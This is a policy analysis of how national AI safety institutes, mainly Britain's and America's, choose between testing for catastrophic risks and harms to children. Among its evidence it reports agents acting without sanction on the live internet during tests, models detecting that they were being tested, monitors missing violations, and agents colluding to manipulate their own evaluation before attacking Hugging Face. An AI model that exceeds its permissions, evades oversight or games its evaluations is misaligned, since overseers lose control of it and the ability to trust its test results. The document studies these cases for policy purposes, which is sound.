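# How AI safety institutes divide their attention between catastrophic risk and harms to children

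## AI safety institutes and the two kinds of harm

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises ministers on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The British body (the UK institute) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently took a longer name that includes the phrase "super intelligence". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries.

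*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate that covered little beyond the safety of advanced AI. Most of their work relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

A small institute with a narrow mandate has to decide which harms to test for. Some are rare and enormous, such as a pathogen released by someone a chatbot coached, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country, or an AI system that its operators cannot stop. Others already reach children, such as sexual abuse imagery made with AI, or a chatbot that encourages a lonely fourteen-year-old's self-harm. Time that specialists spend on one kind of harm is unavailable for the other. How institutes should choose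 depends partly on what they are able to do.

### From access to advice

The UK institute tries to test models before their public release (pre-deployment testing). It has no legal power to require access, so it relies on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to grant it voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal in October as a softening of the Trump administration's stance, which could harden again.

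Accounts differ on how much access the AI Security Institute has. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. The institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. These accounts could both be true if the institute talks with developers' staff but doesn't see documents or data. The type of access affects what an institute could find out about, for example, how a company trained a chatbot to talk to teenagers.

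Once testers have the model, they check what it can do and whether its safeguards stop it from giving harmful output or helping someone misuse it. To test ability, the UK institute has used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster. To test safeguards, a team of its researchers tries to get answers that the model should refuse to give. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Star reports that the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

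The testers then take their findings to the developer, which tries to repair the weakness and reports back. No law obliges it to.

Ministers receive broader advice than a list of faults. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The letter also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) sets out the exchange in full. There was also a new Cabinet committee on AI that day, chaired by Burnham, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line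 in the sand* (2026). The letter was not the only cause of the new committee, since Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies. Still, few technical bodies of this size get this much attention from a prime minister.

Finally, an institute may publish its methods. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now run their tests on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation software. But the UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on models, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes.

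### What an institute lacks

An institute normally cannot license a model, fine its developer or recall the product. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding document, says that the institute will have no role in release decisions and that its evaluations will not certify a system as "safe". ABC News contrasts this with cars, which the US highway safety agency crash-tests, publishing the data and setting national standards. American testing of AI depends on the companies' consent. Even the framework for testing models' hacking ability that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which does much of what an institute does and also regulates the European AI market.

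An institute's influence therefore comes from knowing things that developers, ministers and the public do not, and it has little to offer on subjects where it has no special knowledge.

Acquiring that knowledge takes several scarce resources, the most visible of which is money. The UK institute has £66 million a year, and CAISI has $10 million, about an eighth as much. Staff are harder to get than money. The UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff. Below the senior leaders, their pay is capped at £145,000, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. That warning applies to any new subject, including harms to children. Large-scale testing also takes computing power, for which the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.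 The institutes also need access to models, which a developer or a foreign government can withdraw. Finally, they need ministers' time, which more funding can't increase, and a Prime Minister who has spent the week on loss of control has less time for chatbots and teenagers.

The two kinds of work do not compete equally for all of these resources. A child psychologist studying companion chatbots would not otherwise be testing models for hacking skill. But both kinds of work would need the same managers to supervise them, the same officials to negotiate access, and the same ministers to read the results.

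### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass death, or comparable damage that is hard or impossible to reverse. Institutes focus on three main types.

The worry about chemical and biological weapons is that a model could give a would-be attacker knowledge or practical help that used to require years of training. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can test for these dangers properly, because the tests require access to very sensitive knowledge. This is one of the stronger reasons for having a state institute.

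Cyberattacks range from thefts and outages to attacks that disable power, water or hospitals for long enough to kill many people. Thefts and outages are already common. Burnham told the committee that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Only the most severe attacks are catastrophic, but the same model abilities matter at every level of severity.

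Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, and it can happen without an attacker. Testers look for abilities that would let a system do this, such as deceiving its human operators, copying itself without permission and adapting to attempts to intervene. The letter to Burnham also raised the concern that AI might start building more capable AI without any human involvement.

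The British founding document warns of "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences" but doesn't specify how many deaths make a catastrophe. The phrase "comparable damage" also leaves much to judgement, as the hard cases below show.

### Harms to children

Offenders can use AI to harm children. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes realistic AI-generated images and videos of real or invented children. Offenders can also use AI in grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them.

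A product can also harm a young user without an offender being involved. A general chatbot, or a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support), may encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm or draw a child into sexual conversation. People sometimes call the latter grooming too, which is understandable, but the word obscures the fact that the police have no offender to arrest.

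Slow effects on development are harder to detect. A child who has an AI do the difficult part of every essay may learn less, and one who confides mainly in a companion chatbot may form weaker attachments to people. Each conversation could look harmless, even kind, and any damage would show only when these children were compared with others over years.

The British government's first definition of "AI safety" was broad enough to cover harms to children. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included "deliberate or accidental" harms, psychological as well as physical, to individuals as well as nations, and mentioned chatbots "encouraging harmful actions". An institute that leaves children out is therefore making a choice about priorities. That choice may be a good one, but the institute cannot justify it by the meaning of "AI safety" alone.

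Testers have to work differently depending on whether the harm comes from an offender or from the product itself. For offenders, the test is adversarial. Someone skilled tries to make the model produce what it should refuse, much as the UK institute already does for weapons. Pre-deployment testing helps only if the offender uses a model whose developer cooperates, and it helps much less with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. When the product itself causes the harm, an adversarial test can miss the problem entirely, because the teenager is not trying to defeat the model's safeguards. A tester would need to run long, ordinary conversations between the model and a simulated unhappy user, and then study records of what happens after release. The 2023 document had already proposed studying psychological impacts partly through usage data and incident reports.

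### Four distinctions, often run together

A harm's frequency, severity and timing can vary independently, but people tend to group them when arguing about the two kinds of harm. They describe catastrophe as rare, irreversible and still to come, and harm to children as frequent, limited and already happening.

| Harm | Source | Frequency | Reversible? | Present or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
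| Chemical or biological attack with AI help | Offender | Rare | No | Mass-casualty attack: forecast |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Usually an offender | Small attacks common, very large ones rare | Systems often recover; deaths and leaked secrets do not | Small attacks present, the largest forecast |
| Loss of control | The AI system | Full form would be rare | Perhaps not | Forecast, with minor breaches already in testing |
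| CSAM, and grooming by an offender | Offender | Frequent | No; copies of images persist | Present |
| Chatbot encouraging self-harm | Product | Hard to count | Not if the child dies | Present |
| Slow effects on learning and attachment | Product | Widespread, if real | Unknown | Partly forecast |

None of these categories separates catastrophic risks from harms to children. Biological attacks and CSAM both come from people misusing AI. Loss of control has more in common with a badly behaved chatbot than with a terrorist attack, because the system itself does something its makers did not want. A child's death is as irreversible as any other. The slow effects on children's development depend on forecasting as much as some of the dangers that critics dismiss as speculative.

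*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that policy should foreground risks "we can already measure and reduce" while keeping unlikely catastrophes in view. It relies partly on a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, of which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction. The review is good evidence of what researchers were studying at the time, but little evidence of which risks are largest. Prioritising measurable risks also would not always favour work on harms to children, because an institute can measure a model's hacking ability in an afternoon but might need a decade to measure how companion chatbots affect attachment.

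### Three hard cases

Suppose offenders use AI to produce CSAM on a very large scale, depicting many thousands of real children. The damage would be grave and impossible to fully reverse, but it would not be mass death, and it would accumulate through many separate crimes, so it is hard to call it an event. Even if the release of a single open-weight model made most of those crimes possible, calling the release a catastrophe for that reason would make the invention of the car a catastrophe too. It seems better to keep "catastrophic" for sudden, concentrated damage and accept that a harm outside the definition can be larger in total than some harms inside it. Setting priorities therefore requires comparing the sizes of the harms.

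Now suppose a developer updates a popular chatbot and the new version encourages self-harm in many teenagers at once. This is an event with a date and a common cause. If enough of them died, it would meet the definition of a catastrophe and also be a harm to children caused by a product, so the two categories overlap. The developer could withdraw the update within hours of noticing the problem, though this would not undo the deaths. But the problem would be hard to notice. A cyberattack on a hospital is obvious when it happens, whereas these deaths would be scattered across families and towns, each with its own explanation, and the pattern might emerge only in statistics months later. That makes a fair case for testing such an update before release, however the harm is classified.

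The last case has already happened. In July 2026 the UK institute gave AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, a cybersecurity challenge. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and believes no real-world harm resulted, but it still treats the episode as serious in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

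By the definition above, this was not quite loss of control. The agents went beyond what their operators wanted, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had given no specific instruction against using it this way. It was also not watching the runs live, which is different from watching and being unable to intervene. The incident caused no injury, let alone a catastrophe, but it is evidence about what more capable agents might do with less supervision. An institute that waited for damage before taking an interest would be of little use. The same standard should apply to harms to children. If a chatbot encourages self-harm when a researcher poses as a fourteen-year-old, the test harms no one, but it is evidence of what the chatbot might say to a real child.

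## How the United Kingdom's institute chose its risk areas

The UK institute is the best documented. The British government explained its choice of subjects in the founding document of November 2023 and again when it renamed the institute in February 2025. The institute published its own research agenda in May 2025. The criteria changed each time, and so did the place given to harms to children.

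### Three sets of criteria

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. This goal is unusual for a safety body because it favours dangers nobody has met yet over large but familiar ones. Child sexual abuse imagery was already familiar to the police, even though AI was a new way of making it. The department also said the institute would concentrate on the most advanced systems and take up research that academia and industry could not do or were not doing.

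The first list of topics was nevertheless broad, with four headings: dual-use capabilities (skills in fields such as chemistry or hacking that both attackers and honest users can use), societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, manipulation, privacy, biased output, discrimination and damage to democracy. Harms to children could fit under this heading, as they could under the government's broad definition of AI safety. The department expected the list to expand as the institute grew.

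Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, narrowed the institute's focus to serious risks with security implications and announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

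The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives the most detailed criteria. When choosing subjects, the institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it notably worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to deliver the remedy. It listed six risk areas:

- **Cyber misuse:** people using AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
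- **Dual-use science:** misuse of AI systems that are very good at scientific tasks. The institute keeps the details of this work private.
- **Criminal misuse:** people using AI to help with a range of other crimes.
- **Autonomous systems:** AI that escalates out of control or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge as people use advanced AI widely across the economy and society.
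- **Human influence:** AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, or influences them without their noticing.

The institute did not give CSAM its own heading, but mentioned it below the list as "one emerging area" in which it was exploring ways to help, for both proprietary and open-source models. Three months earlier, ministers had presented the same subject as a main task of a new team. The difference may have been because the team was still being assembled, and work on the subject did grow afterwards, through a protocol with the child-protection organisation Thorn and a law on testing models for CSAM. But anyone who read only the press release would have overestimated how much of the institute's programme concerned children in spring 2025.

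The agenda also contains an inconsistency that matters for children. Its general criteria refer to severe and widespread harm *or* threats to national security, but the introduction to the six areas refers to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *and* threaten national security. A chatbot that damaged the mental health of many thousands of teenagers could meet the first version but would fail the second, because no one would normally call it a national security threat. The inconsistency may only be loose drafting, but an official could find support in the text for either accepting or rejecting a proposal on companion chatbots.

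| | November 2023 | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would it take the country by surprise? | Is it a serious risk with security implications? | Is it severe and widespread, or a security threat, and does advanced AI make it worse? |
| Bias | Included | Excluded | Not among the six areas |
| CSAM | Not among the four headings | A subject for the new crime team | An emerging area |
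| Psychological harm from a chatbot | Included under societal impacts | Not mentioned | Could fit under human influence or societal resilience |

### The new name and the criminal misuse team

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The founding document doesn't quite support this, because it listed biased output and discrimination among the first evaluation topics, and one of its suggested research projects was a way to search training data for bias. Kyle and Hogarth could still have been right about the daily work if the institute had never done much on those topics.

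The main addition was a criminal misuse team working jointly with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The UK government asked the team to explore, among other subjects, ways of preventing abusers from using AI to make CSAM. Earlier that month, ministers had announced that they would outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for making such images, so the team had a government policy to support from its first day.

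The institute also began to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence, through the ministry's science laboratory. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, interpreted this as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, and warned that the models bring security weaknesses of their own. The worry is reasonable, because the institute might end up both testing AI for danger and helping the armed forces to adopt it. It applies much less to the institute's work with the Home Office.

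According to the AI Security Institute, its crime team worked with government partners to write a set of requests for technical help with crimes. Some requests were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded and repeated them to make a much larger set, ran them through a variety of models, and had another language model sort the answers into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial answers. Many substantial answers would suggest that a developer had not trained its model well to refuse such requests. The team told developers about such gaps.

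The institute acknowledged that its method covered only text, measured only whether a model complied, and limited each test to a single request and answer. As published in May 2025, the method for crime could not yet assess the main harms to children, because it could not show whether an image generator would produce CSAM or test a companion chatbot over a long conversation. The institute planned to add images, audio and video, and to study real criminal requests with developers and the police.

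Other teams had made more progress. The institute had more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse and 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. These counts are a poor guide to spending, since one evaluation can cost far more than another. The institute said it could not publish all its methods and objectives because some were sensitive, so it may have been doing more on any of these subjects than it disclosed.

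### Does a harm need a perpetrator?

The 2025 announcement suggests that the institute should study a harm if someone is using AI to commit it, though ministers never stated this rule. Every example in the announcement has a clear perpetrator. Kyle promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", and the announcement excluded biased output, which usually has no culprit. The rule would put CSAM in the institute's remit but leave out a chatbot that encourages a fourteen-year-old to self-harm, because there is no offender and the company presumably didn't intend the harm.

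The rule fits the press release but is a poor description of the institute. Loss of control has no human perpetrator either, yet autonomous systems are one of the six risk areas. Ministers evidently did not think that a security risk needed an offender. Kyle wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people misusing them, and the government gave the UK Parliament the same warning in a written statement on the renaming.

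As part of its work on human influence, the AI Security Institute released RealityTest in June 2026, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers text and speech in five languages and draws on how real users ask the question. A system could fail this test without anyone intending to deceive. The benchmark is also relevant to companion chatbots, since a child who believes a chatbot is a person may trust it more.

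The institute's definitions of human influence and societal resilience would both cover emotional reliance on chatbots and its effects on psychological wellbeing, so the institute could study psychological harm that involves no offender. But none of its six definitions mentions children, and a team that studies influence on "humans" will probably study adults unless someone asks it to study children. This is a gap because findings about adults may not apply to a thirteen-year-old, and because research with children requires different methods, partners and ethical safeguards.

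If the clear-perpetrator test doesn't explain the choice, ministers may have wanted to avoid subjects on which voters disagree, such as bias and free speech. Hardly anyone opposes work against child abuse. That motive would explain the renaming, but not why chatbots that encourage self-harm were left out, since hardly anyone defends them either.

A better explanation is that the Home Office supported the work on CSAM. It wanted the research, could supply expertise and police contacts, and had a use for the results. The announcement named no comparable partner for children's mental health or development, such as the departments for health or education. This is an inference from who appears in the documents, and private discussions could have gone differently. But it explains why the institute took up CSAM even though the subject fits its own criteria poorly. Offenders can use older open-weight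 models, so CSAM is a weak fit for a test based on the most advanced AI, and it also falls outside what most people understand as national security.

Companion chatbots meet the same criteria about as well as CSAM does, and perhaps meet one slightly better. They don't need the most advanced models, but models that remember more and persuade better could make emotional reliance worse. The harm may be widespread, but its extent would have to be measured. Developers hold the conversations, so whether a government research body is best placed to help depends on what they will share. The criteria don't rule the subject out, but it seems to have lacked a sponsor.

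### The institute in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the cabinet included a minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan opened a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), by describing children working in mills. Narayan said that early laws to protect these children achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 Britain set up a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that new laws need institutions with deep expertise. The comparison is awkward for the UK institute, which has the expertise but none of an inspector's powers.

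The speech dealt with the two kinds of harm separately. For what the minister called new social harms, Narayan listed prohibitions, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a social media ban for under-16s. Narayan mentioned the institute in connection with understanding powerful AI systems and with international technical standards. A minister had made a similar division before a committee of the UK Parliament, citing the institute as an example of public-sector capability and online safety as an example of regulation.

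The government tends to handle harms to children through product rules, which involve Ofcom, the communications regulator, and legislation on chatbots, while the institute studies the underlying models. This division could work well for harms that regulators already understand. For a new kind of chatbot, they might first need someone to study how it affects its users, which is closer to the institute's work.

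Responsibility within government has also moved. The Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade issued Narayan's speech, which suggests that those two are now responsible for AI security policy. Yet on 30 November the institute's website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Most likely, the newer department absorbed the older one's work and the website has not been updated. It is less clear which department is responsible for children's online safety. Narayan spoke of working "hand in glove" on social harms with "the Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy", but did not name Nandy's department in that passage, so one department may handle both subjects or they may be split between two.

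The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but these totals give little indication of its priorities. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. It did not break down the £500 million by purpose or risk area. The mention of schools does not indicate a child-safety budget, because the announcement was about cyberattacks.

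#### Is it still fit for purpose?

Eleven days after Narayan's speech, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but described it as "treading a delicate path".

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers. Baroness Lloyd of Effra rejected the idea for the government, replying that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That position became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were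 still sufficient.

MPs have had trouble putting such questions to the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting. The committee had first asked in July and had received no definite answer for almost two months. The delay may have had an ordinary cause, such as summer holidays or a heavy workload. But the institute has no legal rules for ranking risks, so questions from MPs are one of the few public checks on its choices.

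The institute was set up to warn the government, as it did in its 29 November letter to the Prime Minister. It was never responsible for protecting the public from products already on sale, so whether it is fit for purpose doesn't depend on how well it does that.

#### The letter of 29 November

The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The letter mainly concerns recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI unaided. In the passage Burnham read aloud, the directors called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. Burnham then told MPs that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter, but in the transcript Byrne published they fall outside the quotation and are the Prime Minister's own comment.

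The institute's founders had proposed tracking whether AI could help create more powerful systems in 2023, but the evidence had changed since then. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, sets out many of the letter's figures alongside its author's political conclusions. Anthropic reported that AI models led 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The independent evaluator METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result. On cyberattacks, Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that the institute had once found that the length of tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

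The company figures are self-reported by developers, and "led" could cover many arrangements. The institute's own tests are firmer evidence, and more worrying for anyone who relies on testing. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When the institute used the same model to monitor another, it missed 19 per cent of known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

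A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. This is a problem for research on loss of control, and it would be as big a problem for a tester posing as an unhappy teenager, since a chatbot might respond well to the tester and badly to a real child. Better ways to disguise tests or examine a model's internal workings would help with both.

The letter also raises a difficulty for pre-deployment testing, because developers use their strongest models internally for months before any outside body sees them. The danger from recursive self-improvement arises during those months, so a test just before release would come too late, whereas most of a consumer chatbot's risk to children begins at release. Moving an institute's staff into developers' offices, as Burnham has suggested independent experts might do, would help it address self-improvement much more than it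 would help with risks to children.

### What drives the choice

Ministers are the best documented influence on the institute's choices. Kyle announced the new focus, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that its programme has changed in response to "government and international priorities" as well as to changes in AI. Burnham has since given it more work, which takes up staff time. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

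The documents also show that partner departments shape the institute's research within a risk area. The Home Office and the police help it work out how criminals might use AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre does the same for cyberattacks. The case of CSAM supports a fairly strong inference that these bodies also influence which areas the institute chooses.

Developers' consent limits what the institute can test. In May 2024 MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Access had improved by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. In the same debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that President Trump had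 given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. That autumn the institute lost access for 17 days, which showed that developers' consent can also depend on the US government.

Companies' consent may also affect which subjects the institute picks, though this is less clear. A company might welcome free expert help against biological weapons but be much less keen on a government study of how its chatbot affects teenagers, which could lead to a lawsuit. An institute that depends on goodwill would have a reason to avoid such studies. This is speculation, and none of these documents shows the UK institute doing so.

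Staff skills may also have influenced the choice. The institute has recruited technical experts from industry and universities, and lists cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences among their specialities. Extending the work these experts already do is easier than starting on child development. But the institute may have chosen its subjects first and hired people to suit them, and the presence of social scientists suggests that it can recruit outside computing when it wants to.

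Incidents seem to influence the institute's choice of risk areas mainly through ministers. The 2025 announcement cited no incident as the reason for the criminal misuse team. In November 2026, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline days before Burnham's statement on AI, and Burnham referred to it when explaining the change in the government's position. The letter also drew on an incident, the Hugging Face attack. According to ai-monitor's report of the letter, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then took part in the attack, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Both attacks had a date, an identifiable victim and an organisation able to raise the alarm, which harm to children in private chatbot conversations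 often lacks.

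## How institutes elsewhere choose their risk areas

British ministers can add subjects to the UK institute's work, or drop them, by issuing a press release. The American government has similar freedom over CAISI. The European Union wrote its main rule into a statute, which officials cannot change on their own. Most other governments gave their institutes such broad mandates that the founding documents leave it largely unclear whether children's safety is part of the institutes' work.

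### The United States

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to report on ways to stop generative AI from producing CSAM. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the American institute, published that report in November 2024. The report only surveyed technical methods and tested no company's model, but it showed that a standards agency could take on the subject. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

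In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI and gave it new duties, which SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, quoted from the department's announcement. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

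The longer name came in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new term, but its sentence on evaluations is otherwise the same as in 2025. The statement does not mention children.

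The words "such as" leave CAISI's list of examples open, and AI-made CSAM is clearly a demonstrable risk. But CAISI requires a risk to national security, which excludes both this material and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The examples also omit loss of control, which would have been hard to call demonstrable in June 2025, though it would be easier after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. CAISI's rule therefore favours dangers that security agencies already recognise, which include only some catastrophic risks.

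CAISI's published work fits this description. NIST lists assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a task. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. The list includes no work on children. CAISI keeps some of its testing private, so it may be doing such work, but there is no public evidence of it.

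CAISI's partners also suggest a focus on national security. Its taskforce on testing AI for national security had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. They include the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. Homeland Security has investigators who work on online child exploitation, so it could in principle do for CAISI what the Home Office did for the UK institute, but there is no public evidence that it has tried.

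The White House has also taken closer control of the centre. In spring 2026 Lutnick invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A centre that answers partly to the National Cyber Director will probably do more work on cyberattacks and is unlikely to hire specialists in child psychology.

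An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI, as summarised in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* points out that this created a parallel track for national-security testing, which CAISI had led until then. If other agencies took over much of that testing, CAISI would have room for new subjects, but it could just as easily end up with a smaller budget.

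#### What Congress has proposed

Congress could decide which risks CAISI covers by writing its duties into law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee advanced the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill's testing duties cover national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but do not mention children.

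The bill is broader than CAISI's current mission, though. It requires the centre to measure risks from AI "including" those to national security, and it lets the director assess any AI system the director considers relevant. These provisions could give a director authority to study companion chatbots. A lack of resources would be the larger obstacle. The bill authorises $20 million a year and caps specially hired technical experts at 15. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million and no cap, but withdrew both amendments.

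Another clause, which would affect any work on children, would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer had shared with the centre to regulate that developer's related activity. This would make companies more willing to share sensitive material, perhaps including records of how teenagers use their chatbots. But a state regulator who learned from those records that a product was dangerous could not use them to regulate it. This trade-off may be worthwhile for research on biological weapons, where the developer usually wants the weakness fixed, but it looks worse where the developer profits from the behaviour in question.

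A broader draft from the same month shows how much can depend on a definition. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury, or that property damage will exceed $1 billion. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
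- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its action is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot update contributed to the suicides of 60 teenagers, the number of deaths would be above the threshold, but they might well not count, because American law usually treats encouraging suicide as a separate offence from murder. Sixty deaths from a nerve agent made with a model's help would count. The list of routes may have been written without the teenagers' case in mind, but it would still exclude it.

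The draft gives CAISI one duty that could help children, which is to develop tools for detecting and labelling synthetic content. Investigators might use these tools against CSAM, although the clause does not mention it.

In June 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that NIST and CAISI write national benchmarks for the safety of minors, and that CAISI then test the chatbots minors use most. The group's reasoning, as MacKenzie explains in *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*, is that existing and proposed federal and state safeguards rely on age checks and parental controls, and few address the design of the underlying models. A testing body could help fill that gap, since age checks do not protect children who get past them.

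Lawmakers have mostly looked beyond the safety institutes to address harms to children. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill described in Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026), would make companies build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots. Senate legislation would also have the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, study how chatbots affect children's social needs. The foundation is a sensible choice for a study lasting up to two years, but it doesn't test models before release.

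There is no known 2026 instruction telling CAISI to work on harms to children or to avoid the subject. Congress can also put instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, where they attract little notice.

### The European Union

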